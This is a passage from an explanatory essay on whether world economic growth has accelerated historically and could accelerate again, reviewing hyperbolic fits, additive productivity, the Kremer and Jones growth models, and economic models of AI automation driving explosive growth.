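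Roodman also argues that a sequence of such jumps amounts to superexponential growth. Suppose each mode lasts for eight doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before. A mode that doubles output every two weeks would end after about four months, and the next would end in less than a day. An endless series of modes would then fit into a finite time, as the doublings of a hyperbola do. Hanson extrapolates only one more jump, although the pattern gives no reason to stop there.

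### Straight-line productivity

A third group of results points towards slower growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at the start, but only 1.25% by 1987, when TFP had reached 2, and 1% by 2007. On Philippon's reading, the productivity slowdown that has long puzzled economists needs no explanation, because a constant increase is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

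Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to TFP for 1947–1983 and used each to predict 1984–2019. The exponential overshot and the straight line stayed close. In a more systematic test with continually updated trends, the straight line's ten-year forecasts missed by 4.7% of average TFP, against 6.4% for the exponential. At 20 years the errors were 6.9% and 11.2%. To see whether luck could explain the straight line's advantage, he simulated 5,000 histories in which growth really was exponential. Only 2% of them gave the straight line as large an advantage as it had in the real ten-year forecasts. Among the histories that happened to include a slowdown, the share was 4%.

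*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) repeated the comparison with a Bayesian method, which gives each model a starting probability and revises it according to how well the model forecasts the data. For the United States, the data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but by 2022 the probability of the straight line was close to 1, even when the starting probabilities strongly favoured the exponential. The straight line also predicted better in most of the 23 countries studied, where the exponential's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger. The paper also converted American professional forecasters' predictions of labour productivity into predictions of TFP, and these followed the straight line too.

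The method shows which of two models is better, but both could be wrong. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a curve bending upwards less sharply than an exponential might pass their test. The result is compatible with the steady 1.7% growth in American output per person, because that figure depends on equipment, education and the share of people in work as well as on TFP.

The straight line fits a longer period only if its slope changes several times. The yearly increase in American TFP more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, which neither model predicted. Philippon finds earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830 in British output per person since 1500. Growth became faster at each break, so the record still accelerates over several centuries, in a few large steps. Between steps, the yearly increase stays the same, so the percentage growth rate falls. If the present increases continued,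 American TFP growth would be about 0.7% in 2047 and would eventually approach zero. The theory is strong evidence against a smooth exponential, but it is weak evidence against a future jump because it doesn't explain what causes a step or predict when another might come.

### One acceleration or several revolutions?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examines whether growth rose smoothly or in steps before 1800. He challenges the claim, associated with the economist Michael Kremer, that until the twentieth century the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy. He suggests instead that hunting, farming and industrial societies each had their own typical pace of growth, perhaps a very irregular one, and that two revolutions separated them.

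Choosing between these accounts requires knowing whether growth was already speeding up within the farming era, the period when the estimates are least able to show it. Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to world population up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5 for the exponent. The range includes zero, which means no acceleration, and almost reaches Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel doesn't put much weight on the result because the test depends on the quality of the population figures.

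His case for separate revolutions therefore rests mostly on how the societies worked. Hunter-gatherers who moved from camp to camp could accumulate few possessions. Farmers could clear land and breed draught animals, but they depended on plants and muscles for nearly all their energy. Industrial societies burn fossil fuels and pay people to do research. Archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to past population. In several regions, these counts suggest that growth rose suddenly when intensive farming began, although other researchers doubt the method is reliable. The surge in world population after 1500 may partly reflect a single event, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

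Defenders of the smooth curve have several answers. One is that an exponent of 0.55 also leads to infinity, only more slowly than an exponent of 1. Most of the argument for acceleration would therefore hold even if Kremer's exact proportionality were disproved.

Another answer is that growth must have sped up at some point between 10,000 BCE and 1700. World output rose roughly fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate, it would have risen 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before 1 CE, but the estimates show a rise of only about 50-fold. This is a good argument against one steady rate since 10,000 BCE, but it isn't evidence against a farming mode that began around 5000 BCE and gave way to faster growth after 1500. In Roodman's series, output grew 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.08% from then until 1500. An error in the estimate for 1 CE could easily erase or reverse a difference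 this small.

As defenders also point out, a smooth trend with random shocks would produce stretches that look like revolutions, so not every bend in the record should be read as a new era. But when Roodman built such a model, three successive observations, those for 1820, 1870 and 1913, fell outside what it normally produces. His test supports Garfinkel, at least on the Industrial Revolution.

The last dispute is about causes. If growth depended on energy, transport, education, finance and research, and each improved at its own pace, total growth should have risen gradually. A sudden break would require them to have changed together. Garfinkel replies that improvements in some may have triggered improvements in others. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines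 worth inventing, and the machines then supported further growth. That is plausible, but historians have proposed many such causal chains and don't agree on which is right.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a reply to Garfinkel, Holden Karnofsky judged that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well but ambiguously, which seems fair. But the shape of the curve matters less for predicting future growth than it might seem from this debate, because growth might not stay at 3% even if past growth came in separate revolutions. Hanson sees history as a series of such revolutions and thinks another could come within a century, after which output would double in days or weeks. Rejecting the hyperbola leaves open whether there will be another revolution, and two or three past cases are a poor basis for estimating that.

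### What a curve can show without a mechanism

Long-run extrapolation establishes that 3% growth is not a natural limit. World growth has risen by large factors before, and a forecaster in 1700 who projected the previous thousand years forward would have greatly underestimated later growth. This is a good reason to give a further acceleration a real probability, but it is not enough to predict when one would happen. Hyperbolas fitted to closely related data have reached infinity in 2004, 2026, 2031 and 2047, and no growth explosion occurred in 2004.

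A curve also can't show what happens as it approaches the point where it must fail. Roodman simulated an economy that accelerates for thousands of years and then explodes into unlimited growth. He then added natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. The long acceleration looked much the same, but as output took off, resources ran down and output collapsed to zero. Both versions reproduce the general shape of the past, despite their opposite endings.

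The population forecast failed because women in most of the world began to have fewer children. The worldwide average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s, which a more careful fit to the earlier data could not have revealed. An exponent such as 0.55 summarises how strongly growth responded to size under past conditions. To judge whether it still applies, we need to know what caused the growth and whether those causes still operate. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that growth accelerated while higher output led to more people as well as more capital and better technology, and levelled off when higher output stopped leading to more people. If he is right, the old curve can predict future growth again only if something else can take the place of a growing population.

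## Why did growth speed up for millennia and then level off?

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a loop between people and ideas. More people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output keeps more people alive. The link from output to population comes from Malthus. The link from population to ideas comes from the economist Simon Kuznets, who argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses. Because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use what each genius discovers.

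### A model of people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into a short model. Output depends on technology, people and land, and the amount of land is fixed. If land accounts for a third of output, a figure Kremer thinks generous, then

Y = A × p^(2/3)

where Y is output, A is technology and p is population. With 3% more people on the same land, output rises by only 2%, so average income falls by about 1%.

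Population then adjusts until income returns to the level at which births match deaths. A 1% improvement in technology therefore makes room for about 3% more people:

growth of p = 3 × growth of A

Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage. If r is the research productivity of one person,

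growth of A = r × p

Putting the two equations together gives

growth of p = 3r × p

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so population follows a hyperbola with B equal to 1. Suppose 100 million people improve their technology by 1% a century, and their numbers grow by 3%. Once there are 200 million of them, technology improves by 2% a century and population grows by 6%. If technology improved at a fixed rate regardless of population, population would grow only exponentially.

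Kremer built on a similar model that Ronald Lee published in 1988. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup in assuming that people adopt new techniques when crowding forces them to. Kremer objects that on Boserup's view, richer people should have made less effort to invent, but income and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. Roodman points out that growth in Lee's model keeps speeding up but, unlike growth in Kremer's, never reaches infinity at a finite date.

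### How well the model fits

Kremer tested his prediction on population estimates going back a million years. He found that each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual population growth, and that the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as his model implies. The table applies the 0.52 figure to some of the dates he used.

| Year | Population, millions | Predicted annual growth | Actual growth until his next estimate |
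|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but most of that variation comes from the rise since 1700, which Garfinkel left out of his inconclusive test. For 5000 BCE, the line predicts less than a tenth of the estimated growth rate.

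Kremer has a better argument against the idea that knowledge sped up growth by itself, regardless of population. For that idea to fit the population record, each doubling of technology would have to raise technology's growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but growth didn't rise eightfold. Kremer also found that among regions cut off from one another, those with more people advanced faster.

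Kremer argues that the population relevant to a country's technology is everyone whose inventions it can learn about, even after a long delay. This is his answer to the objection that China and India had the most people but did not lead the Industrial Revolution. Belgium was richer than Zaire despite having fewer people because it was better at using technology that others had invented. Kremer accepts that poverty may make people less inventive, so crowding could slow invention in a particular country. But in his model, better technology made the world's population grow without making people poorer, so more people still meant more inventions.

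### Richer people had fewer children

The simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to any improvement in technology, but real populations can't grow that quickly. World population has never grown much faster than 2% a year. If land's share of income is a third, population growth of 2% offsets the gains in income per person from about 0.7% annual growth in technology. Once technology improves faster than this, income per person has to rise.

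At low incomes, population grew faster as incomes rose, partly because fewer people died young. At higher incomes, parents began to have fewer children. Kremer lists several explanations economists have proposed. Higher wages increase the income parents give up to spend time on children, particularly when women's wages rise relative to men's. More education and changes in how families pass money between generations may also lead people to want fewer children. Demographers call this shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition.

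Davidson dates the end of the loop in the richest countries to around 1880. World population growth kept rising until the late 1960s because death rates in poorer countries fell well before birth rates did. That timing fits the postwar peak in output growth.

But lower birth rates can't be the whole explanation. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. The world has about five times as many people now as in 1900, so technology should be improving about five times as fast as it was then. It isn't, most likely because each improvement has become harder to make.

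### When each idea takes more research

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out a model that allows for this. In a slightly simplified form,

growth of A = R / A^β

where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Here an idea means a given percentage improvement in technology. If β is 0, a thousand researchers produce the same percentage growth for ever. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the research needed for the next 1% improvement. If β is 3, it multiplies the research needed by eight.

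For technology to grow at a constant rate, R has to keep pace with A^β, so research effort must grow β times as fast as technology. Rearranged,

growth of A = growth of R / β

With β at 3, research effort has to grow 3% a year to keep technology growing 1% a year. If the number of researchers stopped rising, technology would keep improving, but its growth rate would halve by the time technology was 26% better. A one-time doubling of the number of researchers would double growth at first, but growth would then fall back to its old rate. The lasting result would be a level effect, with technology 26% better than it would otherwise have been.

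Economists call this a semi-endogenous model. Growth comes from research inside the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The share of people working in research can't exceed 100%, so the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence of a positive β in the American economy as a whole and in individual industries, products and firms. In each case they compared a technology's growth rate with the effective number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise wouldn't look like extra research.

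Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. That is growth of about 35% a year, and it held steady for decades. But the number of researchers needed to achieve it rose more than 18-fold over about 45 years, starting in the early 1970s. That is an increase of 6% to 7% a year, and dividing it by 35% gives a β of about 0.2.

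Jones reports less encouraging values elsewhere, with 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. American TFP growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s, while research effort has risen enormously. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the work, the number of drugs approved for a given amount of research fell by 3.5% a year. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and less productive after that, so research in a field may get easier before it gets harder.

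Whether this means that ideas are harder to find depends partly on how ideas are measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* carried a comment questioning the use of percentage improvement as the benchmark. The objection is fair for computer chips, since each researcher was adding tens of thousands of times as many transistors per chip by 2010 as in the early 1970s. But it fails for the whole economy, because absolute improvements also get harder when β is above 1.

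Other critics have measured ideas directly. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a 2025 working paper, follows American firms' patents over more than four decades. It finds that patents per unit of research have increased and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has not weakened much. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports that research in American manufacturing raised productivity by more in 2018 than in 1976, but that new ideas also made rivals' technology obsolete sooner. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

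If these critics are right, β describes laboratory research poorly. It may still summarize the economy well, since neither side disputes that research has increased greatly while growth has not sped up. The disagreement matters more for policy, because if good inventions fail to spread or merely displace one another, changing how firms compete might raise growth without more researchers.

### Steady growth from temporary sources

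If β is 3 and population grows 1% a year, income per person in Jones's model grows only about 0.3% a year in the long run. American income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1950. Jones explains the difference as follows.

| Source of American growth since the 1950s | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people working in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 |
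| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |

The calculation for education starts with Americans' average schooling, which rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, or nearly a year per decade. If each year of schooling makes a worker about 5% more productive, this adds 0.5% a year to output per person. The figure for better use of people and resources mainly reflects less discrimination against women and Black Americans, which let more of them do the work they were best at. Jones calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and he assumes the strength of the link between research effort and growth instead of estimating it here.

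Every source of growth in the table except population growth has a limit. The share of people in research can't exceed 100%, and years of schooling can't keep rising forever. American schooling has levelled off since the 1990s. Once the other sources reach their limits, growth falls towards the rate that population growth can support, which is zero if the population stops growing.

The fall takes longer when β is smaller. Jones gives an example in which technology is growing 2% a year but can sustain only 1%. Half of that gap closes in 14 years if β is 3, but it takes 203 years if β is 0.2, the value for computer chips. A burst of research can therefore keep growth high for a very long time in a field where ideas get harder to find only slowly.

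### Why steady growth is the harder thing to explain

Roodman argues that growth theory suggests acceleration is the normal case and steady growth needs a special explanation, even though two centuries of steady American growth make it look normal. In a model where every input grows by reinvesting output, each round of growth makes the next one either slightly faster or slightly slower. Growth stays constant only if the effects that speed it up and slow it down cancel exactly. Most textbook models avoid this problem by including an input, usually technology or labour, that grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, so they produce steady growth because economists have assumed it.

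Roodman illustrates this with a simulated economy whose technology, capital, population and skills all depend on past output. He ran the simulation twice with the same starting population, but set the other three inputs a third of one percent lower in the second run. In the first run, the economy barely changed for a very long time and then exploded. In the second, inputs wore out faster than output could replace them, and the economy sank into a poverty trap.

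Jones argues that population is the one input that naturally grows at a constant rate, because living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes, and with enough food a colony would weigh as much as the earth within two days. He doubts that any other input could grow this way. For skills to do so, a child whose parents had twice as much education as another child's would have to learn twice as much per hour at school.

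But people, unlike bacteria, decide how many offspring to have, and American population growth has fallen to about a quarter of its rate in the 1820s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. According to Jones's accounting, more schooling and more research made up for slower population growth, but the theory doesn't explain why they did so this evenly. Roodman concludes that the steady period could be a temporary departure from acceleration or a stage on the way to slower growth. Jones's figures point to slower growth, at least while people do the research.

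### Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution

The loop between people and ideas explains a gradual acceleration better than it explains why industry took off in eighteenth-century Britain. Historians have several other explanations, with different implications for whether growth could speed up again.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast emphasise institutions. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament made it harder for the English Crown to seize property or default on its debts, so lending and investing became safer. If growth sped up because property became more secure, countries where it is already secure can't get the same boost again, and another acceleration would require another reform as important.

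Joel Mokyr puts more weight on culture, arguing that educated Europeans came to believe that studying nature could improve everyday life, and that scholars and craftsmen increasingly shared what they knew. On this view, the number of inventors matters less than whether a society encourages them and uses their work. If so, a new supply of ideas might have little effect in a society that resisted change.

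Tony Wrigley argues that the decisive change was in energy. When economies got their energy from plants and muscles, the amount of land limited how much they could produce, and coal removed that limit. If he is right, a further acceleration would depend on how fast energy supplies could grow, no matter how many new ideas there were.

In unified growth theory, set out in 2000, Oded Galor and David Weil tried to explain the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the fall in birth rates with a single model. In their model, technology improved faster as population slowly grew. Faster change made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on teaching each one. Better-educated workers then improved technology faster still. Extra output therefore came to produce more education rather than more people. Because a human lifetime limits how much schooling a person can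 get, the theory suggests that growth could speed up again only if skills could accumulate in some form without that limit.

These accounts are mostly compatible with Kremer's. Better institutions or a more inventive culture would raise r, the research productivity of each person, so growth would jump even if the population stayed the same. This would help explain why output in the nineteenth century rose faster than Roodman's smooth curve predicted. Population size still matters, because the same reforms would have produced far fewer inventions in a world of 5 million people than in one of 900 million.

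### What the loop needs

Kremer's model also shows how hard ideas can become before the loop stops accelerating. If research gets harder as technology improves, the growth rate of population is no longer proportional to p but to

p^(1 − β × land's share of output)

Growth accelerates when this exponent is above zero. With land's share at a third and β at 3, the exponent is exactly zero, and population grows at a constant rate. But farmers also accumulate tools, animals and buildings, and Kremer suggests that when a model includes capital, land's share might be only a tenth. With β still at 3, the exponent is then 0.7 and growth accelerates strongly. Roodman's larger model gives the same condition. If a tenth of output depends on natural resources, growth accelerates as long as β is below 10, and Roodman uses modern American data to estimate that β is 4 in that model.

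Nobody has measured β for ancient or medieval economies, so these figures can't prove that the loop caused the acceleration. They show that growth can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if extra output leads to enough extra research. Before the demographic transition, higher output led to more people, some of whom had ideas. Since then, rich countries have expanded research mainly by moving more of their people into it and educating them for longer. For growth to accelerate again, higher output would have to lead to more researchers, or more of something that can do their work, quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

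## How could AI make growth accelerate again?

If machines could do any worker's job, firms could accumulate labour by manufacturing it. They could buy the machines out of their profits, and the machines' work would help to pay for more of them. Higher output would again lead to more workers, as it did before birth rates fell, but without the twenty years it takes a child to grow up. Davidson describes this as the old loop between people and ideas, with AI systems taking the place of people.

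Whether and how much growth would then speed up depends on what such a machine costs, how much people save, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how heavily production relies on inputs such as land that investment cannot increase.

### Growth without a shortage of workers

In the simplest case, machines do every job, so doubling the machines doubles output:

Y = a × K

K is now all capital, including the AI workers, and a is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year. If people save and invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, then

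growth = s × a − δ

Suppose people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If a, the annual output per dollar of capital, is one third, the economy grows 8.3% − 5% = 3.3% a year, close to world growth today. If a is 1.5, it grows 37.5% − 5% = 32.5% a year. The saving rate is the same in both cases, but a machine takes three years to produce output worth its own price in the first and eight months in the second.

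Today's economy can't grow this way because it needs human workers. If a starts at one third and capital doubles while the number of workers and the technology stay the same, output rises by only 23%, as in the bakery, and a falls to about 0.21. Saving a quarter of output then barely replaces what wears out, and growth stops. If AI workers double along with everything else, a stays at one third and growth continues at 3.3% for as long as people keep saving.

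Full automation therefore changes what growth depends on, but doesn't necessarily make it faster. If a were still one third, an automated economy would grow about as fast as the world does now. Explosive growth requires machines that produce a lot relative to their price.

### What an AI worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough AI hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000. They start from a rough estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. They then divide that by the number of operations a dollar's worth of AI hardware can do in a year, about 2 × 10^18.

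They put AI workers into the standard production function, with weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for other capital, and use American figures for the workforce and the capital stock. With technology held constant, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

At $15,000, this requires saving about 20% of output. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

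The formula also gives a value of *a* for any price. At $15,000, *a* is 1.5, as in the fast-growing economy above. The table shows how growth changes with the price when people save 25% of their income and 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Cost of an AI worker | Output per dollar of capital | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 2.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.65 | 11% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 33% |
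| $5,000 | 3.2 | 76% |

If matching a worker took ten times as much computation as the brain estimate suggests, the economy would grow more slowly than it does today. The $15,000 figure also assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it covers only computation and electricity, not the robot bodies needed for physical work. But Erdil and Besiroglu may underestimate growth by holding hardware prices constant, since those prices have been falling for decades. They also find that delays of a few years between investment and results reduce growth only slightly. High returns might encourage saving, but people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now.

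### When AI also produces ideas

So far we have assumed that technology stays the same. If machines also do research, higher output funds more research as well as more production. But ideas still get harder to find. In Charles Jones's model, β measures how quickly this happens, and it is about 3 for the American economy.

Growth speeds up if an extra 1% of output leads to a further increase of more than 1% after one round of the loop. The extra output pays for 1% more machines, which add 1% to output if machines do all the production. It also pays for 1% more research. Because ideas get harder to find, this research eventually improves technology by only 1/β%, or 0.33%. Together the two effects add 1.33% to output, so the next round starts with a larger increase and growth keeps speeding up.

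When machines do only part of the work, the condition for acceleration is

m + w/β > 1

where m is the weight of machines in production and w is their weight in research. The table applies it with β at 3. The last row allows for land, which is discussed below.

| What machines do | Gain through production | Gain through research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of production and 30% of research | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
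| 30% of production and all research | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 75% of production and 75% of research | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| All production and 30% of research | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| All production and all research | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| All of both, with land a tenth of output | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.23 |

When the total is below 1, each round is smaller than the last. With a total of 0.40, an extra 1% of output leads to another 0.40%, then 0.16%, and soon almost nothing. Growth then continues only if something outside the loop, such as a rising number of human researchers, keeps adding to it. The first row roughly describes today's economy.

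In the second row, AI does all the research, but people are still needed for most production. New ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more research. This loop can't sustain itself because ideas get harder to find faster than research funding grows. Software research may be different if β is much lower there.

According to Davidson, machines now have a weight of about 40%, not 30%. He puts the tipping point at 75% if the weights are equal in production and research, and thinks the economy could reach it this century. But he reports that capital's share of income has risen by only about 5% in twenty years. At that pace it would still be well below 75% in 2100, so reaching the tipping point this century would require much faster automation.

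He puts limited weight on this tipping point anyway, because it depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. In more general models, the important question is whether AI can raise the elasticity between machines and people above 1. Enough machines could then replace any worker, though it might take a great many. If this were true in both production and research, growth would accelerate for plausible values of β, but might not if this were true in only one of them.

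Once an economy passes the threshold, explosive growth could come immediately or take more than a century. In the automated economy where a is one third, if technology is initially improving by 1% a year, total growth starts a little above 4%. Growth then takes about 140 years to reach 30% if people keep doing the research and technology keeps improving at 1%, or about 50 years if machines do the research too. If AI workers cost $15,000 each, growth would be above 30% from the start. Cheap machine labour matters more than automated research for reaching explosive growth soon, but automated research determines whether growth keeps rising.

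### A fixed supply of land

Even a fully automated economy would have a fixed supply of land, sunlight and some minerals. If land accounts for a tenth of output, doubling all the machines would slightly less than double output, and m can't exceed 0.9.

If land is fixed and machines do everything else, growth accelerates as long as land's share of output is below 1/β. Kremer's model of people and ideas has the same condition, with people in place of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for 1/β in the United States, so growth would accelerate unless fixed inputs accounted for about a third of output or more. Land's share in a modern economy is well below that, so they consider acceleration the normal result of their model.

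Land makes a bigger difference if people still do the research. Each round of the loop is then 0.9 times the size of the last, so the rounds add up to ten times the original increase (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 10% a year without accelerating. The same progress in technology would produce growth of 1.4% in an economy with a fixed number of human workers and a weight of 0.3 for machines, so automation would make growth about seven times as fast.

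These calculations assume that the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is exactly 1, so land's share of output stays the same however many machines there are. If machines are poor substitutes for land or energy, the share of these inputs will rise as machines multiply, until the total falls below 1 and the acceleration ends. The models can't show how long that would take.

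### From Hanson's machines to Epoch's simulator

Hanson was an early sceptic of the idea that one invention could speed up the whole economy. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he used the growth formula above but counted skills as capital and education as saving. On those definitions, people save 56% of output, capital returns 15% a year and 5% of capital wears out each year, which gives 3.4% annual growth.

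He argued that making some investments far more profitable might not raise growth at all. Rival firms race to be first with any promising project and start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, which uses up most of the extra profit. To raise growth substantially, a technology would have to improve even the worst investment anyone was willing to make. Computers hadn't done this, partly because the people who understood how to apply them remained scarce and expensive to train.

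Machines that can replace labour are a good candidate for such a technology, because almost every investment needs workers. In September 1998, Hanson announced a model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* in which such machines could easily raise growth tenfold or more. In the later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the change is gradual. At first, computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise because people have better machines to work with. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

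In Hanson's numerical example, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. He assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate that AI doesn't affect, so the speedup doesn't require AI to invent anything. It comes mainly from his assumption that computer productivity doubles every two years, or grows 41% a year. Once computers do the work, total output can grow about as fast as computers improve. The number of machine minds would grow even faster, so consumption per mind, counting both machines and people, would fall.

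Davidson (2021) tested whether the result depended on one model by adding AI workers to several models of ancient growth and several of modern growth. With plausible parameter values, growth accelerated in all the ancient-growth models and most of the modern ones. The exception was a cautious version with a fixed input and no AI research, in which growth rose to a higher but steady rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review a wider set of models, with outcomes ranging from a moderate acceleration to infinite output at a finite date.

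The models discussed so far mostly take automation as given. *GATE* (2025), a simulator from Epoch AI, tries to explain how it happens. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. The resulting computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it, determines what fraction of human tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available for each. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

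*GATE* includes some of the frictions that simpler models leave out. Building data centres or factories faster costs more per unit, and a user can add a fixed input such as land. Saving varies because an imaginary planner chooses it to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. But the user still has to assume how much computing power full automation would take. The simulator can calculate what follows from that assumption, but not whether it is right. *GATE* also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, shortages of training data, and new tasks that might appear as old ones disappear.

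In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank human tasks by complexity and suppose that machines work their way up the ranking. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can do. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people never run out of work that machines can't yet do, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Output then depends on machines alone, as in the first example in this section.

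Wages can fall even before that. As machines take over tasks, displaced workers compete for the tasks that remain, and their work stays valuable only if investment in new capital is fast enough. Korinek and Suh also find that automating productivity growth could raise the incomes of both workers and owners of capital, while a shortage of inputs that can't be reproduced could make wages fall further.

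| Model | What AI does | Assumption that drives the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2001 | Eventually most jobs | Computers become twice as productive every two years | Growth rises from 4.3% to 45% |
| Davidson, 2021 | All production and research | Output buys AI workers faster than ideas get harder to find | Growth keeps rising |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, AI research | All production and research | Fixed inputs make up less than about a third of output | Growth keeps rising |
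| Erdil and Besiroglu, constant technology | All production | An AI worker costs $15,000 or less and people save 20% | Growth of about 30% or more |
| *GATE*, 2025 | A growing share of tasks | Enough computing power automates the remaining tasks | Depends on the user's settings |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | All tasks, or never quite all | Whether human tasks have a maximum complexity | Wages collapse, or may rise forever |

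### What the models assume

In most standard models, growth rises if machines can do people's work and output can be used to make more of them. The models don't provide evidence that such machines are possible, which is mainly a question about AI. Economists who disagree about that question can get very different forecasts from the same equations.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared published forecasts ranging from a few percent of extra output in a decade to explosive growth. They concluded that the forecasts differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't.

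Full substitution is also a very strong assumption. An AI that passed every professional exam but couldn't repair a roof would not meet it, and a few tasks left to people could hold back the rest. Davidson accepts this, and thinks explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use. The AI might not need to be a perfect replacement for people.

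A second assumption, that the theory of growth is right, has some support. If growth ultimately depends on the number of people, as Charles Jones's model implies, then sustained economic growth should roughly match the fastest population growth, at a few percent a year, and it has. Davidson puts a probability of about 75% on population growth being the ultimate explanation for the past century's steady growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also find the theory persuasive, but note that a larger workforce might achieve less if the real driver of growth is good institutions. They warn that the models have never been tested in an economy where labour was this easy to produce.

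Davidson puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying these gives more than 10%, and in an appendix he says his own figure is about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 are about even.

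Economists who specialise in growth have been far more cautious. In a 2018 survey that Davidson discusses, none of the experts gave more than a 10% chance that income per person would grow faster than 6% a year on average until 2100. The questionnaire didn't mention advanced AI, so it's unclear whether they had dismissed it or hadn't considered it.

### Benjamin Jones's objections

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, did consider them in detail. He had earlier written *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, and Davidson's condition for acceleration extends a model from that paper. He praised the report but thought 30% growth very unlikely.

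Benjamin Jones first objects to the historical precedent. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so it might rise tenfold again, to 30%. Jones replies that the ratio depends on which early growth rate one chooses. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case the increase is about three percentage points, and growth has never risen by anything close to 27 points.

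Davidson agrees that the ratio is sensitive and says he now relies on it less. But he imagines two economists in 1600, when growth had risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. The one who measured that rise in percentage points would have wrongly ruled out growth of 3%. This is a fair reply, but it gives no reason to expect the next increase to be tenfold too.

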